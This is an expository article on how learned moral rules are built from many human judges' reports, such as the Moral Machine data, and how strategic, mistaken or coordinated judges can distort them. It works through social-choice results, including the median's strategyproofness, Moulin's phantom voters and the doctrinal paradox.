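# Strategic and adversarial judges in learned moral rules: honest reporting, factions and the limits of majority-style learning

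## Moral rules learned from many judges, and the ways a judge can misreport

Researchers build a learned moral rule by showing many people a set of dilemmas, recording what each person would do, and fitting a formula to the answers. They can then apply the formula to dilemmas that nobody has judged. Researchers have tried this for self-driving cars, kidney allocation and sharing out donated food. Training a language model on people's ratings of its answers works in much the same way. The method draws on machine learning and social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

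Researchers usually ask the public because nobody has a moral theory precise enough to program. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes aggregating people's opinions because ethicists have argued over principles for centuries without settling them. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) adds that even if ethicists did agree on what a self-driving car should do in a crash, their work would be useless if the public disliked the answer and refused to use the cars.

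Each person who supplies judgments is a judge. What a judge submits is a report, which can differ from what the judge believes. An aggregation rule, such as the mean, the median or a majority vote, combines many reports into one result. Judges who coordinate their reports form a faction.

### From dilemmas to a rule

The best-known collection of such reports comes from the Moral Machine, a website that a team led from the MIT Media Lab opened in June 2016. Each screen shows a car whose brakes have failed and two possible outcomes, and the user clicks on the one they find preferable. Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test the effect of the possible victims' gender, age, fitness, social status, species (human or pet) and number, with two dilemmas for each characteristic. The dilemmas also vary in whether the car must swerve, whether passengers are at risk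 or only pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors produce about 26 million possible dilemmas. Awad and colleagues gathered 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

The visitors were self-selected, and the authors warn policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what societies want. Two other features of the site matter for misreporting: users could play as many sessions as they liked, and after each one the site showed them how much each factor had weighed in their decisions compared with the average of all other users. The comparison was meant to interest users, but it also gave them the information a judge would need to push the average in a chosen direction. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, which reuses the data, keeps only the 51,122 respondents who answered all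 13 dilemmas and drops anyone who answered several times.

Noothigattu and colleagues turned an earlier batch of these clicks into a working decision rule in four steps.

1. **Collect comparisons.** They used 18,254,285 choices between pairs of outcomes from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. A list of 23 numbers describes every outcome: how many there are of each of 20 character types (a girl, a male athlete, a dog), the total count, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
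2. **Fit a model of each person.** Judge *i* gets a list of weights βᵢ, one per feature, and the score of outcome *x* is the weighted sum βᵢ·x. The model puts the probability that the judge prefers *x* to *z* at Φ(βᵢ·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve: equal scores mean a coin flip, and a wide gap means near certainty. The fitted weights are the ones that make the judge's actual answers most probable.
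3. **Summarise the models.** The summary is the plain average of everybody's weights, β̄ = (β₁ + … + β_N)/N.
4. **Vote at run time.** Faced with a real set of options, the car scores each one with β̄ and takes the highest. The authors show that the common voting rules, applied to the summary model, would all accept that option, so the car never has to count votes.

Averaging is the step that matters to anyone who wants to influence the result, because the system uses only the average, β̄, at run time, and any change to it affects every later verdict. The fitting step also gives more influence over β̄ to judges who answer consistently. A judge who always follows one consideration gets larger weights than one who follows it most of the time, because a steeper curve fits unwavering answers better.

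The method works as designed. On simulated judges with known weights, it picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per judge and 92.4% with 100. On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of two-way dilemmas. These figures measure how closely the method follows the judges' reports, not whether those reports were honest or the verdicts good.

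In a related project, the Pittsburgh nonprofit 412 Food Rescue had a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees teach a system where to send donated food. Noothigattu and colleagues describe these judges as well informed and unusually thoughtful, which is an advantage over the Moral Machine's anonymous respondents. But in a panel of thirty, each judge's report makes up a thirtieth of the average, compared with less than a millionth in the Moral Machine, and some of these judges represent organisations that receive the food. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Moral Machine results as a benchmark, grading language models by how far their preferences lie from the human average, so any distortion in the original responses carries over into the grades.

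### Four sources of a wrong report

Honest error is probably the most common kind of misreporting. People misread, get tired and change their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people changed their answers when asked which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs came back twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved many trade-offs. Some of these changes may be real moral learning, which Keswani and colleagues think a system should follow, but it should ignore changes caused by fatigue or wandering attention.

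Noothigattu and colleagues believe that averaging cancels out much of the noise in their data. That is reasonable when people's errors point in different directions, but much less so when people make the same errors. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026), which uses verdicts from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's conduct, lists popularity and herd behaviour among the biases that majority voting can amplify.

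A judge who exaggerates strategically knows the honest answer but gives a different one when this brings the learned rule closer to the judge's own view. Suppose a judge in the kidney study thinks that past violent crimes should count slightly against a patient, and expects everyone else to count them heavily. An honest report lowers the average weight a little. A report that crime should not count at all lowers it further and brings it closer to what the judge believes. In a survey of paired cases, the judge would exaggerate by choosing the patient with the criminal record in some close comparisons where the judge really favours the other patient. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a worst case in which one exaggerating judge makes the results of a language-model training method almost arbitrarily bad.

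Some evidence suggests that people change their answers when they know a machine is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Those participants changed their behaviour in ways that would teach the AI to offer fair splits, whether or not they stood to benefit from the training.

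This does not prove that people acted strategically. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from WashU, the researchers' university, Kool explains that the team did not ask about motives and that the setting may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do people think fast or slow when training AI* examines that question in three more experiments on the same game. The answer matters for design because changing incentives can discourage a calculated lie but may do little about a reflex.

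Judges can coordinate their misreporting as a faction. A patients' association, for example, might ask its members to answer every kidney comparison by years on the waiting list and ignore the other seven features in the survey, even though most members privately care about life-years gained as well. One such ballot among a thousand would barely change the average, but two hundred would change it visibly. Because these ballots all err in the same direction, recruiting more honest judges would dilute the error without cancelling it. One person with many accounts can produce the same effect, which is a good reason to drop repeat respondents. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting rules and markets that computers learn from data, lists resistance to coalitions of realistic size and knowledge among the unsolved problems.

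Adversarial sabotage does not require a moral view. A vandal might choose whichever option kills the most people, or a competitor might want the finished product to embarrass its maker. Security researchers use the word "poisoning" for tampering with training data to change what a model learns. When there are few judges, a single bad one can distort the result substantially. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pooled the moral judgments of four language models and then added a fifth judge that answered at random. Under plain averaging, the random judge came out closest to the consensus. Because the fifth judge had no aim, the experiment tests sensitivity to random answers more than to malice. A saboteur who chose each answer carefully could presumably do at least as much harm.

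It is seldom possible to tell from the reports alone which of these explains them. A judge who always picks the patient with the longest wait might be tired, strategic, malicious or part of an organised group, or might sincerely believe that only waiting time matters, so sincere dissent can look exactly like manipulation.

### What the designer is trying to get right

How much harm a false report does depends on what the rule is for. A designer may want the rule to represent the judges' views fairly, as an election does, or to recover a correct moral standard, the intended concept, using the judges' reports as imperfect evidence of it. Noothigattu and colleagues draw on both aims. They describe the car's choice as the one that society regards as least catastrophic, which fits the aim of representation. But they also quote a position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues suggesting that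 pooled views may be morally better than any one person's because individual mistakes cancel out, which assumes that a correct standard exists. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) adopt the second aim more explicitly in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, where they look for results as close as possible to an "approximate" ground-truth ethical principle.

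These aims can conflict even when every judge is honest. In the Moral Machine data, the probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing old ones. A German government commission on automated driving had ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age. A designer who wants to represent the public has to follow the Moral Machine responses. Finding the correct standard requires deciding whether the public or the commission is right, and collecting another forty million responses would not help with that decision.

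*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that preferences are facts about people and may rest on prejudice, so it is doubtful that combining them in any way can establish what ought to happen. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to a model that Jiang and colleagues had trained on crowd judgments, calls learning ethics this way a category error when no ethical framework supports it. Both objections are serious for anyone who presents the crowd's average as morally correct, but a designer who promises only to represent the crowd can largely accept them.

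Let *t* be the judges' true views, *r* their reports, *f* the aggregation rule and *c* the intended concept. A designer who wants fair representation cares how far f(r) is from f(t), the result that honest reports would have given, while one who wants the right standard cares how far f(r) is from c.

If the goal is to represent the judges fairly, the earlier judge who hides a mild concern about criminal records to offset a harsh majority is unfairly taking influence from the others, even if that judge is morally right. When the goal is instead to recover the intended concept, the lie is bad evidence, and the harm it does depends on which way it moves the rule. If the correct standard gives criminal records no weight, the lie improves the rule. A sincere prejudice damages the rule as much as a lie with the same content would, even though a fair representation has to include it.

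Treiman and colleagues treat the changed behaviour in the ultimatum game as a bias in the data. It is a bias if the data are meant to record how people normally act, but it may make them a better record of what people think is fair.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows that averaging weights gives a minority less than proportional representation even when everyone is truthful, and that it also leaves room for strategic reporting.

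### Making lies unprofitable, or making them harmless

An incentive guarantee means that lying does not pay. Suppose uᵢ measures how much judge *i* likes the resulting rule, and hold everyone else's reports fixed. The most the judge can gain by lying is

max over all reports rᵢ of uᵢ(f(rᵢ, others)) − uᵢ(f(tᵢ, others)).

Researchers who train such systems call this quantity regret. An aggregation rule is strategyproof if regret is zero for every judge, whatever the others report. Many learned systems are trained only for low regret on sample data, and An and Du warn that the computer's search for the lie that benefits a judge most can fail to find it. A system may then look safe in training but still be manipulated by a judge who searches more thoroughly.

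A robustness guarantee restricts the effect of lies. For a fixed number *k*, it limits how far f(r) can move when *k* of the reports change in any way. It doesn't depend on motive, so it covers both tired judges and saboteurs. But it usually holds only up to some share of bad reports, and those reports can still shift the result slightly.

A method for combining judges' reports can remove the incentive to lie without limiting the damage a saboteur can do, or limit the damage without removing the incentive. Suppose a method picks one judge at random and adopts that judge's report. Nobody gains by lying, because a report counts only if its author is picked, and then the author wants the honest report to stand. But if a saboteur is picked, the saboteur's report becomes the learned rule. Another method, for numerical ratings, drops the highest and lowest tenth and averages the rest. A few extreme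 ratings can't move the average far, but a judge whose rating is just inside the cutoff can still gain a little by exaggerating.

The choice between an incentive guarantee and a robustness guarantee depends on which wrong reports a designer expects. An incentive guarantee assumes that judges want a rule close to their own views, so it doesn't protect against honest mistakes or against vandals who have no such preference. It may also fail against a faction, because a lie that wouldn't help any judge acting alone can help several who lie together. A robustness guarantee protects against a faction as long as the faction stays under the limit. Neither guarantee corrects a prejudice that most judges sincerely share.

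## Why the mean rewards exaggeration and the median does not

The simplest setting in which to look for an incentive guarantee is a single moral question answered on a single scale. Suppose five judges grade the wrongness of an act from 0 to 100, and their honest grades are 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90. The mean is 52, and the median, the middle grade when the five are sorted, is 50.

The judge at 60 thinks 52 is too lenient. By reporting 100, this judge raises the total from 260 to 300 and the mean to exactly 60. In general, a judge who wants the mean of *n* reports to be *t* must report *n·t* minus the sum of the other reports, which here is 5 × 60 − 200 = 100. This fails only when the required report is off the scale. The judge at 40 would have to report −20, so this judge reports 0 and brings the mean down to 44. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Strategyproofness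 of the Geometric Median* that if the scale has no ends, a single voter can put the average anywhere.

The statistician Francis Galton complained in 1907 that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness". A larger panel reduces each judge's influence on the mean but doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. If 300 of 1,000 judges think the score should be 60 but report 100, the mean rises by 12 points.

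Under the median, the judge at 60 cannot raise the result by exaggerating. Any report of 50 or more leaves the median at 50. A report of 45 lowers it to 45, and a report of 10 lowers it to 40, both worse for a judge who wants a higher number.

### Why no judge, and no group, gains by lying

The general proof needs one assumption, that each judge has single-peaked preferences. This means that one point on the scale is best for the judge, and results get worse the further they lie from it on either side. The two sides need not match, so a judge may mind leniency much more than harshness.

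Take an odd number of judges, hold everyone's report fixed except one, and put the fixed reports in order. There is an even number of them, so two stand in the middle. Call these *a* and *b*, with *a* no larger than *b*. Then the median of all the reports is

- *a*, if the remaining judge reports anything below *a*;
- the judge's own report, if it lies between *a* and *b*;
- *b*, if the judge reports anything above *b*.

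So the judge can only choose a result from *a* to *b*. If the judge's true view lies in that interval, an honest report produces exactly that result. If it lies outside, an honest report produces the nearer end, and every other available result is further away on the same side. No lie can do better, so the median is strategyproof. For the judge at 60, the other grades are 20, 40, 50 and 90, so the interval runs from 40 to 50 and an honest report produces 50, the closest available result.

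The judge doesn't need to know *a* or *b* for this to work. In *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) stress that this is an advantage of strategyproof rules in general, since honesty remains the best policy even for a voter with wrong beliefs about the others.

The median is also group-strategyproof, meaning that no coalition can misreport so that some members gain and none lose. Suppose a coalition lies and the median rises from its honest value, *m*. More than half of the judges would honestly report *m* or less, so the median can rise only if at least one of them joins the coalition and reports more than *m*. That member wanted *m* or less, so the rise leaves them worse off. The same argument in reverse applies if the median falls, and if it doesn't move, nobody gains. In the example, the judges at 60 and 90 can't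 raise the median on their own. They need help from a judge at 50 or below, who would be worse off as a result.

A judge can still move the median by bribing another judge. If the judge at 60 pays the judge at 50 to report 60, the median becomes 60 and both may be content. The proof doesn't cover saboteurs either, and how far they can move the median depends on how many there are.

### Even panels, yes/no questions and quantiles

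Suppose the judge at 90 drops out, leaving 20, 40, 50 and 60. The two middle grades are now 40 and 50, and the usual convention takes their midpoint, 45. This convention restores the incentive to lie. The judge at 50 can report 60, which makes the middle pair 40 and 60 and moves the midpoint to 50, the judge's true grade.

To fix this, a designer can avoid averaging the two middle grades, either by announcing in advance that the lower one always wins (or always the higher), or by adding one fixed vote to make the number of votes odd. A fixed vote at 0 makes the grades 0, 20, 40, 50 and 60, with median 40, which is the same as taking the lower middle grade. A fixed vote at 50 would give 50. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, also mention drawing lots between the two middle values. Judges still gain nothing by lying, provided the lot doesn't depend on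 the reports, because lying doesn't help them whichever of the two values is used. However, two identical sets of reports can then yield different moral rules.

Majority voting on a yes/no question is a special case of the median. If we code "permissible" as 0 and "wrong" as 1, the median report from an odd number of judges is the majority's verdict. Every preference is single-peaked because there are only two options. A judge who thinks the act is wrong therefore can't gain by reporting otherwise, as long as the judge cares only about this verdict and the designer doesn't combine it with others.

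The proof also works for quantile rules, which take the report at some other fixed position, such as the second lowest or the ninth in every ten. The interval argument is the same, with different neighbours in the roles of *a* and *b*. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives the extreme case in which the result is always the lowest report, so nobody who wants a higher result can raise it by exaggerating. On yes/no questions, quantile rules become supermajority rules. With five judges, taking the second-lowest report means that the act counts as wrong only if four of the five say so. A designer who thinks false accusations are worse than missed ones can require a supermajority without giving anyone a reason to lie.

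### Moulin's fixed votes

In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Hervé Moulin (1980) studied rules that take one best point from each voter and treat all voters alike. Such a rule is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences exactly when it is the median of the *n* real reports and *n* + 1 fixed votes, which later writers call phantoms. The designer chooses the phantoms before seeing any reports.

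One direction is easy to prove because phantoms are additional reports that the judge can't change, so the interval argument still applies. The argument about coalitions applies too, since no coalition includes a phantom.

The more surprising part is that no other rule is strategyproof. Jennings and colleagues give the intuition. Under a strategyproof rule, a judge whose report is below the result could lower it to the bottom of the scale without changing the result. Otherwise, a judge with a suitable single-peaked preference would gain by switching between the two reports. Similarly, a judge whose report is above the result could raise it to the top. The rule's results for all possible reports therefore follow from its results when every judge reports either the bottom or the top of the scale. If the rule treats judges alike, only the number of judges at the top matters in these cases. That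 number ranges from 0 to *n*, which gives *n* + 1 cases, and the results in those cases are the phantoms.

Some choices of phantoms make poor moral rules. If all of them sit at 50, they outnumber the judges and the answer is always 50, so the rule is strategyproof but useless. If the rule must adopt any grade on which all judges agree, one phantom has to sit at each end of the scale. Those two cancel out, leaving *n* − 1 to place freely. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) states the theorem in this form: the rules with *n* − 1 free phantoms are the only ones that treat voters equally, respect unanimity and are strategyproof. The plain median puts half of the *n* − 1 phantoms at the bottom and half at the top, while a quantile rule divides them unequally between the ends.

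The theorem also extends to scales with separate steps and to judges with unequal influence, both of which matter for moral surveys. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) proves versions of it for any set of points on a line, which includes a five-step scale from "fine" to "very wrong". A designer who wants to give doctors more influence than other judges, for example, can use what *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) calls a generalised median voter scheme. This scheme attaches a fixed ballot to each possible set of judges instead of each possible number of them.

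### Spreading the phantoms evenly

The plain median can take no account of a minority's views. Suppose 60 of 100 judges think an act is entirely innocent and report 0, while 40 think it is completely wrong and report 1. The median is 0, the same as if the 40 had not taken part.

Adding 101 phantoms at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 brings the total to 201 votes, so the median is the 101st. The 60 judges and the phantom at 0 fill the first 61 places, and the next 40 phantoms run from 0.01 to 0.40, so the 101st vote is 0.4. This matches the minority's share, as the mean would, but no judge can gain by lying because the rule is still a median with fixed votes. Jennings and colleagues prove that this is the only strategyproof rule with that proportional property. They also show that it maximises expected welfare among strategyproof rules when judges' ideal points are equally likely to fall anywhere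 on the scale and welfare depends on the Euclidean distance between those points and the result.

Whether 0.4 is a better answer than 0 depends on what the designer wants. It is fairer to the 40 judges if the goal is to represent a divided public, but it is a little odd as a moral verdict, since none of the hundred judges believes the act is four-tenths wrong. Both rules are strategyproof, so that property doesn't settle the choice between them.

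Another drawback of the evenly spaced version is that, unlike the plain median, it depends on the choice of scale. Dietrich and List observe that the median needs only an ordering of the answers, whereas an average needs a scale on which equal gaps mean equal amounts. It is far from obvious that the step from 40 to 50 in wrongness is as large as the step from 80 to 90. If a designer stretches the upper half of the scale, the middle judge stays in the middle. But phantoms that were evenly spaced on the old scale are no longer evenly spaced on the new one, so a designer who spaces them evenly has to decide which scale is right.

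*Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) studies judges who all act strategically and know each other's ideal points. Under the mean, judges who want a lower result report the bottom of the scale and judges who want a higher one report the top, with at most one judge in between. Once nobody can gain by changing their report, the result is the same as evenly spaced phantoms would have produced from honest reports. In the paper's example, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the ideal points are 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85, and the honest mean is 39. With full strategic play, the reports become 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, and the mean is 40, the same as under the phantom rule. A designer who uses the phantom rule gets that result directly and keeps naive or scrupulous judges from losing influence to skilled strategists.

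Many organisations trim extreme ratings to deal with exaggeration. Figure-skating competitions have dropped the highest and lowest marks, and compilers of benchmark interest rates drop the top and bottom quarters. In the five-judge panel, dropping 20 and 90 leaves 40, 50 and 60, with an average of 50. If the judge at 60 reports 90 instead, one of the two 90s is dropped along with the 20, and the remaining grades of 40, 50 and 90 average 60. The judge still gets the desired result, with a smaller exaggeration than the plain mean required. Louis and colleagues define a stable outcome under strategic play as one that no group of judges can improve on for all its members. They prove that with any amount of trimming short of the full median, all judges except possibly one report grades at the ends of the scale in such an outcome.

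### Why unordered options are different

A median requires answers that can be placed on a scale, and many moral choices have no scale. Suppose seven judges must choose which of three patients, A, B or C, gets a single kidney. The patient with the most votes wins, and A wins ties. Three judges back A and three back B. The seventh prefers C, then B, then A. An honest vote for C leaves A and B tied, so A gets the kidney. The seventh judge does better by voting for B, who then wins by four votes to three.

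A cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that when there are at least three options, any of which can win, and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite. The theorem covers only rules that don't use chance, so it doesn't rule out picking a judge by lot.

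The theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking, so it does not apply to an ordered scale with single-peaked preferences. Three options ordered low, middle and high can be ranked in six ways, and single-peakedness rules out the two that put the middle last. With ten grades, only 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are single-peaked. Under the median, a judge who wants a higher result cannot raise it by misreporting and can only lower it, which a judge would prefer only under one of the excluded rankings.

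### Judges who dislike the middle

Single-peakedness seems a fair assumption for grades of wrongness. Somebody who thinks an act deserves 60 will usually regard 55 as a smaller mistake than 30. The assumption also roughly holds when a judge cares only about a threshold, for instance because the system refuses to help with anything graded above 70. Moving the result towards such a judge's own grade never makes the outcome worse for that judge, which is all the proof requires.

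The assumption that judges prefer results closer to their own view is shakier when the scale measures a policy. For example, a scale might measure how much weight a self-driving car should give to the ages of potential victims, with 0 for no weight, 100 for counting every remaining year of life, and 50 for halfway between. One judge might favour 100 because years of life are what matter, accept 0 as a principled refusal to discriminate, and despise 50 as discrimination without a rationale. If the other two judges report 0 and 50, this judge's honest report of 100 makes the median 50, the result this judge likes least. Falsely reporting 0 makes the median 0, which this judge prefers.

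The same preferences can also leave majority voting without a clear winner. Suppose the judge at 0 likes 50 second best and the judge at 50 likes 100 second best. A majority then prefers 0 to 50, 50 to 100, and 100 to 0, so no option beats both of the others. *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (2025) traces such a cycle in public spending to one voter with peaks at both ends. If that voter had only the upper peak, the middle option would beat each of the others by two votes to one, as the economist Duncan Black's 1948 work on single-peaked preferences implies.

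One such judge does less damage to the median than the example may suggest. The interval argument applies to each judge separately, so the others still have no reason to lie, whatever the judge who hates compromise reports. That judge also needs to know a good deal about the others' reports. Had they been 0 and 100, an honest report of 100 would have won, and the lie would have lost that result. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) studies how much a voter must know about the others to manipulate a median scheme without risk once preferences need not be single-peaked.

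The problem grows when many judges feel this way. *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Circle* analyses a wider class of preferences that allows for extremists on a one-dimensional question, and several classic impossibility results return. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) mixes ordinary voters with voters who have a worst point and prefer results further from it. In that setting, any strategyproof rule that never misses a chance to make someone better off without making anyone worse off either can select every point on the scale or chooses only among the extreme points. A designer can get some idea of the danger by asking each judge a follow-up question, such as asking someone who answered 100 whether they would prefer a final result of 50 or 0.

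### What people do in the laboratory

Louis and colleagues tested the mean, the trimmed mean and the median on 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each round the software put students into new groups of five and gave each student in a group a different ideal point between 1 and 100. Everybody could see all five ideal points and watch the others' votes change on screen until time ran out. A student earned 100 points minus the distance between the group's result and their own ideal point. Each student used only one of the three rules, for 80 rounds (76 in one session, because of a technical fault).

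| Rule | Average distance from vote to own ideal, all students | The same, for the student in the middle | Average distance from result to the middle ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 20.28 | 16.98 | 16.95 |
| Mean without highest and lowest vote | 19.53 | 14.27 | 13.26 |
| Median | 12.54 | 2.78 | 2.30 |

Most votes under the mean and the trimmed mean were at one end of the scale. Trimming made almost no difference to how much people misreported overall, which gives little support for using it to cure exaggeration. It may still be useful, because Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023) report in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, the published version of the study, that it raises the average payoff. Under both averaging rules, the results were closer to the strategic prediction than to the honest one, though honest voting still explained part of them.

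Under the median, the result was close to the middle student's ideal, as the theory predicts, with an average gap of 2.3 points. But students still exaggerated. The two with the most extreme ideals in each group voted 18.60 points away from their ideals under the median, about the same as the 18.68 under the mean. They had no reason to vote more honestly, because a student whose ideal is 90 when the median is 50 gets the same result from reporting 90, 100 or 55. Honesty under the median is never worse than lying, but for most judges it usually isn't strictly better either.

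In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) found even less honesty in a harder task. They had 120 participants in Karlsruhe, in groups of five, divide 100 units of money among three projects. Some groups used the mean, while the others took the median for each project and rescaled the three medians to add up to 100. Only 18.96% of votes under the median rule matched the voter's true ideal, against 6.18% under the mean. The rescaling means that the median rule isn't fully strategyproof, but that can't explain the low figure, because none of the participants who could have exploited the loophole found it. A better explanation is that most of them knew their vote made no difference. About 60% of votes under the median rule were best replies to honest voting by the others, and people whose vote could decide the result were honest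 29.86% of the time, against 16.23% for the rest. In a questionnaire, some participants said they had been trying to irritate the others.

People also learned to exaggerate. When groups used the mean and members couldn't see one another's ideals, 21.05% of votes were honest in the first round and 2.34% in the fifth, excluding one role for which honesty was the best strategy. That should worry anyone who shows judges the average between repeated sessions, as the Moral Machine did. But these participants were defending, for money, a number that a computer had assigned them, and they faced no penalty for lying. Someone who reports a real moral conviction may care about telling the truth for its own sake, a possibility Dietrich and List also raise. It is reasonable to expect less lying in a moral survey than in these experiments, though how much less is a guess.

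Even so, both experiments support using the median. Puppe and Rollmann's participants earned an average of 39.27 units per round with the median and 33.33 with the mean, although the obvious strategic outcome was the same under both rules. But a designer who uses a median should be careful about using the reports for anything else, because the median protects only the final number. It gives judges far from the middle no reason to report their true grades, so the reports may be a poor guide to how strongly people disagree and poor data for fitting a model of each judge.

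## Manipulation when moral questions are logically linked

The median protects against manipulation when judges answer one question on one scale, but applying a moral rule usually involves several questions whose answers must be consistent. For example, a rule might say that an act is wrong if and only if it breaks a promise and nothing excuses it. A judge who applies this rule has to decide two premises, whether the act broke a promise and whether it lacked an excuse. Together they determine the conclusion, whether the act is wrong. Three judges can accept the rule and still disagree about the premises in a particular case.

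| | Did it break a promise? | Is it without excuse? | Is it wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. Judge 2 thinks there was a promise but also a good excuse, such as a medical emergency. Judge 3 thinks there was no promise, but that there would have been no excuse for breaking one. But if the panel takes a majority vote on each question, it concludes that the act broke a promise, that nothing excuses it and that it isn't wrong, which contradicts the rule all three judges accept.

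The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) quotes Kornhauser and Sager's admission that they had no clear understanding of how a court should handle it. The philosopher Philip Pettit later recognised that other groups that vote on related questions face the same problem, and named it the discursive dilemma.

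The problem persists in larger panels. If three judges answered both premises by tossing coins, their majority verdicts would contradict one another in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers. In a very large panel of coin-tossers, only about a quarter would find the act both promise-breaking and unexcused, so the majority would almost always say "not wrong". But a majority would still accept both premises about a quarter of the time, and the panel would contradict itself almost every time that happened. Real judges agree with one another more than coins do, which should make contradictions rarer in clear cases, but designers need a panel most for unclear ones.

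### Voting on the reasons or on the verdict

A panel can avoid the contradiction by voting on fewer questions. Under premise-based voting, it votes on the promise and the excuse, then applies the rule and concludes that the act is wrong. Under conclusion-based voting, it votes only on whether the act is wrong. It then concludes that the act is not wrong, but takes no position on why.

Dietrich and List's 2007 article *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* reports two arguments for premise-based voting. First, some supporters of deliberative democracy want a group's decisions to follow from reasons the group has also decided on. Second, premise-based voting has a better chance of reaching the correct conclusion if each premise is either true or false, every judge is more likely than not to get each one right, and certain assumptions about independence hold.

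On the other hand, under premise-based voting, judges can collectively condemn an act that almost none of them thinks is wrong. If 51 of 101 judges see a broken promise and 51 see no excuse, the act counts as wrong, though the two groups may have only one judge in common. With a third condition, such as that the promise was voluntary, three judges who each reject a different condition would together condemn an act that all three consider innocent.

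Premise-based voting also gives judges a reason to lie. In the example, honest answers lead to the verdict "wrong", which Judge 2 rejects. If Judge 2 falsely denies that the act broke a promise, only Judge 1 still says that it did, so the premise fails by two votes to one and the panel concludes that the act isn't wrong. Judge 2 gets the verdict Judge 2 believes is right, but the panel's finding about the promise is false. Judge 3 could get the same verdict by falsely claiming that there was an excuse. Under conclusion-based voting, neither judge gains by lying, because an honest "not wrong" already counts towards the verdict they want.

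### Opportunities to lie and reasons to lie

Dietrich and List's 2007 article separates the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive to do so. A judge can manipulate a question if they disagree with the panel's answer to it and could make the panel agree with them by reporting differently, perhaps on other questions. An aggregation rule is non-manipulable if no judge ever has such an opportunity, whether or not they would want to use it.

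Unlike non-manipulability, strategyproofness depends on what judges want, because it requires that no judge ever prefers the result of a lie. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but may not want a panel to say so, because taxes would rise. The owner then has a reason to lie even in a simple majority vote, which is non-manipulable. The two conditions coincide when judges want the panel to share their answers, meaning that no judge prefers one result to another that matches the judge's views on all the same questions and perhaps more. *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) points out that research on linked judgments has no standard definition of manipulation, so a designer should check which definition a guarantee uses.

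If judges may submit any consistent set of answers, a rule is non-manipulable exactly when it meets two conditions:

- **Independence:** the panel's answer to a question depends only on the judges' answers to that same question.
- **Monotonicity:** extra support for an answer never overturns it.

To see why independence is necessary, suppose two sets of answers both say "not wrong", but the first leads the panel to "wrong" and the second to "not wrong". A judge who sincerely holds the first set can get the verdict they believe by submitting the second. Judge 2 is in this position, since the honest and false reports both say "not wrong" and differ only about the promise. If a rule satisfies both conditions, only the judge's answer to the question itself matters, and switching to an answer the judge disbelieves can't help.

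Conclusion-based voting meets both conditions. Premise-based voting meets them on the premises but not on the conclusion.

The article then proves an impossibility theorem for a wide class of linked questions, which includes the promise case provided the judges also vote on the rule connecting the premises to the conclusion. Suppose an aggregation rule always gives complete and consistent answers, and every answer that logic leaves open can win under some set of reports. Such an aggregation rule is non-manipulable only if it is a dictatorship. This result is the counterpart for linked judgments of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on choosing among three or more options.

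### Judges who care about the verdict and judges who care about the reasons

Whether Judge 2 would lie depends on what Judge 2 cares about. Dietrich and List call judges outcome-oriented if they care only about the conclusion and reason-oriented if they care only about the premises. A reason-oriented Judge 2 wouldn't deny the broken promise, because that would make the panel wrong about a premise this judge cares about. Premise-based voting is strategyproof when all judges are reason-oriented.

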